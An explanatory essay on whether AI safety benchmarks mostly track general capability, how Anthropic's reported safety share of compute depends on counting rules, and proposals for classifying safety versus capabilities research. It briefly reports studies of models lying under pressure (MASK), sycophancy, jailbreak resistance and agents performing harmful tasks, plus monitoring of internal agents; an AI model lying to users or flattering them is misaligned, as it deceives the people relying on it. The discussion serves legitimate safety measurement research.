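Ren and colleagues collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. From each score, they subtracted the benchmark's average and then divided by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

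They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many related measurements. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, because a model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the rest. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score.

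Finally, they correlated the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number meant a less safe model. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

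Suppose five models take two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.2 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 55 | −0.3 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.1 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 75 | 1.9 | 70 | 50 |

Model E is 20 points above the average in mathematics, where the standard deviation is 14.1, so its standardised score is 1.41. Its standardised reading score is 1.22. The first component gives two positively correlated benchmarks equal weight, so E's capability score is (1.41 + 1.22)/√2, or about 1.9. The component captures 96% of the variation in this example.

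On truthfulness, only C and D are out of order, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For jailbreaks, Σd² is 24, so ρ is −0.2. By the study's reasoning, the truthfulness benchmark mostly measures capability and the jailbreak benchmark measures something else.

Five models are too few for that conclusion. If the truthfulness ranking were random, a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, would still occur one time in twelve. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark scores with people's ratings, warns that even with ten models, correlations weaker than about 0.65 could arise by chance.

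The capability score also depends on which 12 benchmarks go into it. As a check, Ren and colleagues correlated the safety scores with an estimate of the computing used to train each model, and mostly got similar results.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

These are some of the correlations they found. A positive number means that more capable models got better safety scores.

| What the benchmark tests | Chat models | Base models |
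|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Calibration, by RMS calibration error | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Bias, when the text contains the answer (BBQ) | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Bias, when it does not (BBQ) | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Robustness to deliberately tricky text (ANLI) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
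| Resisting jailbreaks written by people (HarmBench) | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.89 | −0.91 |

(The calibration rows show the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of the capability score.)

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low but set no equally definite threshold for high ones. For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks that contributed to the capability score had correlations with it of 0.62 to 0.90 for chat models. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA fall well inside that range, although neither benchmark contributed to the score. This is good evidence that they ranked these models much as a capability benchmark would.

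The "half" refers only to the benchmarks in the study, so we can't infer from it that half of safety research is really capabilities research. The researchers left out fields without well-established benchmarks, including transparency and the detection of hidden backdoors. Some of them had helped build benchmarks they were testing. Of these, HarmBench and WMDP did well by the study's standard, while ETHICS did badly.

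The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model that is always 70% sure, and right 70% of the time, scores

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

while one that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error compares only confidence with accuracy, and it is zero for both. A company could therefore use the Brier score to present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

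Some questions in the BBQ benchmark have no answer in the text and test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Others state the answer and serve as a comparison, and these mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used scores on the second kind as a safety measure for its Gemma models, even though the benchmark's creators had made clear what those questions were for.

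On WMDP, a model gets a higher safety score by answering fewer questions correctly, so more capable models naturally do worse and the correlation with capability is negative. No one could use WMDP to present a more capable model as a safer one, but it tracks capability at least as closely as ETHICS does. The size of a correlation therefore bears on what a benchmark measures, and its sign determines whether a company could use the benchmark for safetywashing. The size of the differences between models matters too. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so a benchmark on which every model scores between 70 and 71 could correlate perfectly with capability even though the differences are too small for a company to present as progress on safety.

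### Comparing models and changing one model

The study compares different models, but a researcher with a new safety method usually changes one model and measures the result. Suppose a method raised every truthfulness score in the invented example by 20 points without affecting mathematics or reading. Truthfulness would improve with no gain in capability, but the rankings would stay the same, so the correlation would still be 0.9.

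A benchmark's correlation with general capability is not enough to classify a method that raises scores on it. TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 is a good reason to doubt that the gain Zou and colleagues got from steering reflected greater honesty, but only other tests on the same model could settle whether it did.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this, saying the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. However, they don't expect researchers to keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that adjusted for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks on which more capable models don't automatically score better. Their worry is reasonable for product announcements, which compare whole models. It applies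 less to a paper that reports one method's effect on one model, because readers can check whether the model stayed the same.

*Safetywashing* reports that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets used in scalable oversight research, have correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with general capability. It concludes that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability. But oversight experiments often use such questions to compare a judge's accuracy with and without help, as Khan and colleagues did with debate. The correlations concern how well models answer the questions themselves, so they are weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge. The criticism applies better to weak-to-strong generalization, where a method succeeds by recovering ability of any kind.

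### Separating honesty from accuracy

A fairer test of honesty has to establish separately what a model takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first put a model under pressure to say something false about a fact, for example by asking it to write publicity for a client. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to see whether its answer is consistent. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, they count the statement as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer is correct.

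Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This supports the complaint that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. The scoring may account for part of the negative correlation, though. A model with no consistent neutral answer can't contradict itself, and smaller models were less consistent, which would make them look more honest. A model that evaded every question would also get a perfect honesty score.

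Simple methods improved honesty much more easily than the correlation of −0.60 across models might suggest. Instructing Llama-2-13B to be honest raised its score by 8.8 points, and training it towards more honest internal activations raised the score by 13.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger gain from steering Llama-3.3-70B, whose score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%.

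The same gap between scaling and targeted work appears in AI agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, found that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

### Which models, and when

All the language models in the original study's main analysis were open models available by mid-2024. Eight of the 26 chat models came from the Qwen1.5 family. Models from one family share data and training methods, so these eight provide less independent evidence than eight unrelated models would. GPT-4o, which the researchers added in an appendix, was clearly more capable than any model in the main analysis.

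Ren and colleagues say their results generally don't change much for base models. This is true for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but the correlation for BBQ's unanswerable questions changes sign, and the one for jailbreaks is much stronger among base models. Post-training may explain the difference in jailbreaks, because chat models' resistance depends partly on how hard their developers trained them to refuse, which can vary a great deal between equally capable models.

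The correlation with general capability also depended on the form of the answers. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the correlation for truthfulness fell from 0.81 to 0.33. It was 0.73 when the answers had to be both truthful and informative. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment, but it needs knowledge to give a true and informative answer.

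A strong correlation in a small sample of models can disappear when more are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on several safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, success at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The same R-Judge measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20.

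Correlations can also change as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but that the trend reversed in even larger models. In 2024 Ren and colleagues suggested that ANLI might also have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models. They recommended rechecking the correlations whenever developers adopt new training techniques.

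Another problem is that capable models tend to come from companies with plenty of money for safety training. If those companies did the most safety training, safety scores would rise with capability even if capability had no effect on safety. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them, so developers' choices affect safety.

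### Later studies and newer benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive follow-up, largely supports the original finding. It tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although some of the correlations were negative. The broad findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

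Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had found a low correlation with general capability for questions of this kind, so the result may depend on the models and the scoring.

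The follow-up found that sharing a scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. Most of the tests behind the original capability score are multiple-choice, and so is the version of TruthfulQA that correlates highly with that score. Some of the apparent shared capability could therefore be skill at multiple-choice tests.

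The original study recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, much as others had advised researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and capability. Some recent benchmark papers do this, with very different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. In *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, attacks succeeded more often against more capable models, with a correlation of 0.96 for text and 0.53 for images. Both papers use Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

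Ren and colleagues included the LMArena ratings, under an earlier name, among their alignment benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. *PropensityBench* uses the same ratings to measure capability. Researchers still have to decide which benchmarks count as safety and which as capability before they can run the correlation test, which was supposed to avoid arguments about labels.

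### Important and trivial properties

A property can correlate with capability and still matter a great deal for safety. Ren and colleagues argue that if more capable models will be more truthful anyway, safety researchers can do more good on problems that scale won't solve. That is sensible advice if truthfulness improves soon enough and by enough, but a rank correlation can't establish either. Model E in the invented example is the most truthful of the five, but it gets 30% of the questions wrong, which could be disastrous in a system that gives medical advice.

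A high correlation with capability can be a sign that safety work has succeeded. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If every developer adopted a training method that made larger models harder to jailbreak, scores on jailbreak benchmarks would start to correlate with capability. Researchers could then move on to other problems, but the correlation would not make the method capabilities research.

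Ren and colleagues also warn that more capable models are not necessarily safer overall. A model may become both more truthful and more useful to someone building a weapon.

Conversely, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as the study acknowledges. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have almost no correlation with capability. A real example is the R-Judge measure that had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. It is the share of safe behaviour that a model correctly labels safe, so a model that labelled everything safe would get a perfect score and never catch a dangerous agent.

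Benchmarks can also be too narrow. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. Even if benchmark scores depend little on capability, all the benchmarks could miss a new way for models to cause harm. The researchers also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

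To show that a benchmark measures a safety property, researchers need evidence that it agrees with other tests of that property after they adjust for capability. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the part of each benchmark's ranking of models that knowledge tests could predict, then correlating what remained. AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models give harmful help when jailbroken. That estimate comes from 19 models, and plausible values ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 after the researchers accounted for the small number of companies that made the models.

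## How counting rules change Anthropic's safety share of compute

People can judge a company's commitment to safety research by the resources it devotes to it, as well as by benchmark scores. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 showing that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% in the AI-driven part of that R&D.

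Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company uses compute, how much of its R&D is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic hopes the public will use such measurements to follow AI development, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Whether the 6% rises or falls could depend as much on how Anthropic classifies dual-use work as on what its researchers do.

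### What counted as safety

*Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (Infobae, 2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work. Some research in all three fields also improves capabilities, so the safety share depends heavily on how dual-use work is counted. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, and that it called its figures conservative for that reason.

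How conservative the 6% safety share is depends on how much R&D compute went to work that served safety and capabilities equally. Counting half of that work as safety would raise the share to 6.5% if the work took up 1% of R&D compute, and to 11% if it took up 10%.

Most dual-use work isn't exactly balanced between safety and capabilities. Anthropic presumably counted a project that mainly advanced safety entirely as safety work, and gave no safety credit to one that mainly advanced capabilities. Suppose a quarter of the credit for each dual-use project belongs on the other side. Dividing the credit would then subtract at most 1.5 points from the 6% counted as safety, but it would also add a quarter of the compute used by dual-use projects in the other 94%, which could easily exceed 1.5 points. So "conservative" is probably a fair description of the 6% figure if the aim is to avoid exaggerating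 safety's share.

Dean and Larsen (2026) use a stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes regular company reports on compute that auditors could use to verify that a company had slowed its capabilities research. They count compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. If a third of Anthropic's 6% safety share had such an effect, the share would fall to 4%. Taken literally, the rule would count very little research as safety, since most studies of a model teach researchers something that could help them improve it. But elsewhere in their proposal, Dean and Larsen allow "minimal" side effects. They admit that they can't draw a crisp line, and they care mainly that no company can get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

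In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain why someone might want to err toward counting work as capabilities. Companies may redescribe their work to get around a limit, and the simplest definition that could withstand this would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that a company under a limit can still use its remaining compute to improve safety. But they would much rather label a harmless project as capabilities work than overlook one that speeds up AI.

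That preference makes sense for a legal limit but less for measuring whether safety research is keeping up, because a rule that undercounts safety work could make a well-funded programme look neglected.

Some press accounts changed the meaning of Anthropic's figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means watching what agents or users do, and a company can devote a lot of compute to it without doing any safety research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the 12% is the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research used, in which case it wouldn't measure safety work. Soni, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the two percentages as safety's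 share of all R&D compute and its share of AI-driven R&D compute.

### Why the share is higher for AI-driven research

Anthropic's agents may spend twice as much of their effort on safety as the company as a whole does, or large training runs may explain the difference between the 12% and the company-wide share. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training massive frontier models.

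Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of R&D compute, with 6 going to safety work and 50 to large training runs that people directed and that included no safety work. If agents drove the same fraction of the safety and capabilities work in the other 50 units, safety would make up 6/50, or 12%, of AI-driven compute. That would be higher than safety's 6% share of all R&D compute only because the AI-driven total left out the training runs.

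The numbers in this example are invented to fit, and the true explanation may be a mixture. Still, the two percentages allow one real inference. If a is the fraction of R&D compute that AI drove, and Anthropic used the same definition of safety for both figures, then the safety work that AI drove can't exceed all the safety work:

0.12 × a ≤ 0.06

AI therefore drove at most about half of the R&D compute that week. Anthropic's measurements of automation don't narrow this down much. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August and that AI led or collaborated on more than 90%, but Anthropic calculated these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. A training run that uses much of the compute can account for little of the work in those records.

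### Numerator, denominator and unit

To calculate a safety share, a company has to choose a numerator, the compute it counts as safety work, and a denominator, the total it compares this with. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company's compute might break down: 64% for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, 21% for serving customers and 7% idle. If the other R&D is all safety research, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

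| Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All R&D | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All R&D and misuse classifiers | 11.1% |

Differences like these make Anthropic's 6% hard to compare with OpenAI's 20% pledge or the call by Bengio and others for at least a third, because only the 6% is a share of one week's R&D compute.

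The choice of week also affects the result. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capabilities, and 40 of those 94 go to a single training run. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, the safety share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 10%, even though the safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier development. Part of any rise in the safety share could then come from a drop in total R&D compute.

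Compute is only one way to measure safety's share of research, and it works best for research that uses a lot of it. A company might spend $10 billion a year on R&D compute and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff budget, it receives $900 million of the $12 billion total, or 7.5%. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a percentage of all R&D spending, because a rising percentage could indicate that AI is replacing researchers. As that percentage rises, safety's share of compute should become a better guide to its share of spending.

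Compute used for shared infrastructure is harder to assign. An interpretability team may study a model that took far more compute to pretrain than to study. Counting part of the pretraining as safety work would make the safety share look much bigger, even though the company would have trained the model anyway. It seems more sensible to count only the extra compute the team's research required. If the company trained a model solely to test a safety method, that extra compute would include the whole training run.

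Counting monitoring as safety work would also make safety compute grow along with capabilities research, even if no one did more safety research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents run on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and that every action they take passes through a monitor first. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running agents, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, a company that doubles its capabilities agents must also double the compute it spends monitoring them. Dean and Larsen want company logs to link each monitoring job to the work it monitors, so that an auditor could count the job's compute as part of that work.

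### Dual-use work and the direction of the trend

Even when everyone agrees on the denominator and the unit, dual-use work can reverse a trend. Take an invented company that uses 100 units of R&D compute each year:

| | Safety only | Dual-use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 6 | 10 | 84 |
| Year two | 5 | 20 | 75 |

Its safety share depends on the attribution rule:

| How dual-use work counts | Year one | Year two | Trend |
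|---|---|---|---|
| As other work | 6% | 5% | Down |
| As safety work | 16% | 25% | Up |
| Half each | 11% | 15% | Up |
| Left out of the total | 6.7% | 6.3% | Down |

A critic could say that the company is neglecting safety, and the company could say that it has greatly increased its safety work. Both could base their claims on the same records and correct arithmetic.

The first three rules are versions of one formula. If S is the safety-only compute, D the dual-use compute, T the total, and w the fraction of dual-use work that counts as safety, then

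safety share = (S + wD) / T

The share is 6 + 10w per cent in year one and 5 + 20w per cent in year two. The two are equal when w is 0.1. Anyone who credits more than a tenth of the dual-use work to safety will find that the share rose, and anyone who credits less will find that it fell. People don't need to agree on the exact value of w to agree about this company's trend, as long as they are all on the same side of 0.1. (The formula gives every dual-use project the same weight, whereas one could instead weight each project by its estimated effect.)

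The counting rule also affects which work a company has an incentive to relabel if it wants to report a higher safety share. If dual-use work counts as other work, moving 5 of the 20 dual-use units into the safety-only category would double the year-two share, from 5% to 10%. If dual-use work counts as safety, that move has no effect, but relabelling 5 units of other work as dual-use would raise the share from 25% to 30%. Both changes add five percentage points, but the proportional increase is much larger under the first rule.

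Changing the counting rule between years can exaggerate the change in safety's share of compute. If the company counted dual-use work as non-safety work in year one, then counted half of it as safety work in year two, it would report a rise from 6% to 15%. If it used the same rule in both years, the share would fall by one point or rise by four, depending on the rule.

Safety research can also grow while its share of compute falls. If the company's total compute tripled in year two with the same proportions, its safety-only work would grow from 6 units to 15, while the share fell from 6% to 5%. The number of units matters to people who care whether safety researchers have enough compute for their experiments. People who worry that capabilities are advancing faster than safety would care more about the share.

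### Work that is neither kind

So far "other" has included everything that doesn't serve safety, and much of it may not advance general capabilities either. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo argues that, for people worried about artificial general intelligence, most machine learning research belongs to neither category, because it improves performance in a fairly narrow area and is unlikely to help much outside it. He calls this applications research. For example, a team that tunes a model to read invoices may be doing useful commercial work without bringing more general AI any closer.

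Ngo complains that comparisons of the number of alignment and capabilities researchers often ignore the difference between general capabilities and applications research. Imagine a field of 10,000 people, in which 200 work on alignment, 800 on general capabilities and 9,000 on applications. If everyone outside alignment counts as a capabilities researcher, the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers is 1 to 49. If applications researchers are a separate group, it is 1 to 4, and hiring another 200 alignment researchers would change the balance much more than under the first count.

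This distorts counts of the whole field more than figures from a company like Anthropic, where a larger part of the research is aimed at general systems, but it can still affect a compute share. If we leave out dual-use work, and 24 of the 84 units of other work in year one went to narrow product development, the safety share is 6/90, or 6.7%, with the product work included and 6/66, or 9.1%, without it.

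A count that leaves out applications research should also leave out narrow safety work, such as testing a single medical product, or safety's share will look too large. Some product work also stops being narrow over time. Coding was once one application among many, but coding agents now help build AI models, so a better one may speed up capabilities research in general. Westover and Sheffield would exempt "narrow product development" from limits on capabilities work, but they suggest dropping the exemption if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies.

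### Comparing how much AI helps each side

Shares of compute measure an input to research. Three of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose can instead compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research: tests of AI systems on research tasks, trials that compare AI systems with people and with human-AI teams, and surveys of staff. All three require someone to sort tasks or teams into safety and capabilities first.

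Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, which both safety and capabilities research need. Chan and colleagues therefore want more tests of work that may be more relevant to safety, such as interpretability and red-teaming. They are right to hedge, since interpretability research has also inspired new model architectures. Even a perfect sorting of tasks would not show differences in how much time researchers spend on each.

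Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast for everyone and helps with nothing else. Coding takes up 60% of a capabilities researcher's time and 30% of a safety researcher's. The capabilities researcher now needs 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 0.6, of the time a project used to take, and works 1.67 times as fast. The safety researcher needs 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.8, and works 1.25 times as fast. A coding test would show that AI helps both equally, while an accurate staff survey would show that it helps capabilities researchers much more. The survey would be the better guide to whether safety research is falling behind.

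Surveys usually go out by team, so their results depend on which teams count as safety. Suppose AI makes 20 people on an alignment team 1.3 times as productive, 30 people in post-training 2.0 times and 50 people in pretraining 1.8 times. If post-training counts as safety, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.72 for safety and 1.8 for capabilities. If it counts as capabilities, they are 1.3 and about 1.88. Publishing each team's result would avoid the problem by letting readers group the teams themselves.

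Chan and colleagues point out that ambiguous, long projects favour people and AI working together, while well-defined ones favour AI working alone. If the safety tasks in a trial are vaguer than the capabilities tasks, AI may look worse at safety research when it is only worse at vague tasks. Pairing each safety task with a capabilities task of similar length and clarity could reduce this problem.

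Another of their metrics tracks how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. If they need half as much as a year earlier, compute efficiency has doubled. This measures capabilities progress well. A matching measure for safety would need a safety score that researchers trust and that doesn't rise simply because models become more capable.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies distribute their compute, mainly as a sign of automated research, which could shift compute towards running models inside the company. They note that someone still has to develop systems for classifying the compute. Calculating Anthropic's safety share would also require such a system to separate safety work from capabilities work, which is harder than separating the training of models from their use.

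### What others need to recompute the share

The most useful addition to a published safety share would be the amount of dual-use compute. With the safety-only amount, the dual-use amount and the total, readers can apply whatever value of w they prefer. It would be even better to split the dual-use compute into work that mainly serves safety, mainly serves capabilities, or serves both equally. To apply the rule Soni describes, Anthropic had to decide which compute was evenly balanced, so it could presumably publish at least that amount with little extra effort.

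A company should also break down its total compute, listing large training runs, narrow product work, monitoring, customer use and idle chips separately, because people disagree about which of them belong in the denominator. The figures should cover more than one week, or at least include the range over several months. If the company considers its total compute a trade secret, it can publish an index of the total that sets the first period at 100. Readers could then still tell whether the safety share rose because safety work grew or because the total shrank.

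When a company changes its counting rule, it should recalculate earlier figures. It should also explain who classified the projects and whether they did so before or after seeing the results. Otherwise, a project could start out classified as capabilities work and be reclassified as safety work once it had produced a safety paper.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on compute confidentially, perhaps for release as industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the totals would mean little unless the companies used the same counting rule. If two companies both had the year-one figures from the invented example, but the first counted dual-use work as other work and the second split it in half, their average safety share would be 8.5%, which neither rule gives.

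Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks or so, with the method, an estimated error rate and the ratios used to convert different chips into a common unit. They would also have the company describe, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, and the descriptions were honest enough to reveal it, the chance of at least one mislabelled project appearing in the sample would be

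1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. This sample can't show whether a company has counted safety work as capabilities work, as Anthropic's rule for evenly balanced work may do. Recomputing the safety share would also require a random sample of the capabilities projects.

Dean and Larsen want a third party to audit the disclosure and the law to penalise false reports, starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of total compute, auditors could verify the cut in their example, where capabilities R&D falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They could not verify a change in the safety share from 6% to 5%, so a company that publishes a safety share should give a separate margin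 of error for it.

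## Two proposals for sorting research without the labels

Anyone who calculates a safety share must first decide which work counts as safety, and two proposals offer a firmer basis for this than a project's label. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that researchers measure a method's effect on both capabilities and safety. Richard Ngo thinks the effects of research are too hard to predict, and would instead classify it by the kind of question the researchers are trying to answer.

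### The balance between safety and capabilities

A more intelligent AI system can be safer because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous because it is better at causing harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this with people, who can be quick-witted and knowledgeable without being honest or kind. If a method improves both a safety score and general capabilities, it may not have reduced overall risk.

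They therefore ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means making systems safer than they would be by default. For instance, pretraining makes models more robust, but developers would do it anyway. More cautious researchers would try to avoid raising general capabilities at all.

RLHF does badly by this standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training a model on users' preferences across many tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather train models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two.

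They recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and whether anyone can use it to raise general capabilities. For the second, they suggest measuring something that tracks general capabilities, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Their worked example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags unusual inputs so that a person can review them or the system can switch to cautious behaviour. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random ordinary input, so guessing scores 50%.

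Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against ImageNet accuracy and found that more accurate classifiers are generally better at detecting anomalies. A method can therefore raise AUROC just by improving the classifier, which makes the model no safer than any other model of the same accuracy. But some methods did better than accuracy alone would predict. One can write the difference as

gain beyond default = AUROC − AUROC expected at that accuracy

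Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 76% and an AUROC of 80%, and the expected AUROC rises by half a point for each point of accuracy. Three invented changes to the model would then compare like this:

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected AUROC | Gain beyond default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 80% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| New detection method | 76% | 86% | 80% | 6 |
| Both | 80% | 86% | 82% | 4 |

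Unlike the correlation test, this comparison applies to a single method. It also works better than the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika mention loosely, because a method with no effect on capabilities would have an infinite ratio, however little it improved safety.

Finding out whether anyone *could* use the method to raise capabilities is harder, because an accuracy test measures only what happened on one occasion. For example, anomaly detection might lead to better active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this was unlikely to matter much because research in each field had rarely used ideas from the other. This is a judgement about the future that no measurement on the finished model could replace.

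### The questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire of 15 items, the X-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) The first eight items are about how the work might reduce such risks, and the last is for caveats. The other six cover side effects on capabilities:

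| Item | What the researchers consider |
|---|---|
| 9 | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities |
| 10 | One way it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer |
| 11 | Whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study |
| 12 | Whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions |
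| 13 | Whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the same skill in people |
| 14 | Whether it advances safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities |

Researchers answer items 9 and 10 in writing and tick a box for any of the others that apply. A tick counts as evidence against the work, though Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive. Ouyang and colleagues would have had to tick item 12 for InstructGPT, since they aimed to make a model more helpful and better at following instructions.

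By contrast, researchers tick item 8, in the first part of the sheet, if their approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value, because developers under competitive pressure may then refuse to use it. The ideal method would neither reduce capabilities or economic value nor add to them. Lightman and colleagues presented the negative alignment tax of process supervision as good news for safety. On this sheet, process supervision would avoid a tick at item 8 but get one at item 12 because it improves reasoning.

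### The answers for representation engineering

Zou and colleagues completed the questionnaire for their paper on reading and steering a model's activations. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who designed the questionnaire, coauthored the paper and so helped answer it.

For item 9, they wrote that the work mainly improves transparency and control. They reasoned that general capabilities don't improve "in any broad way" because the underlying model stays fixed and they only nudge its behaviour. For item 10, they named the danger that people might worry less about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder. They left items 13 and 14 unticked.

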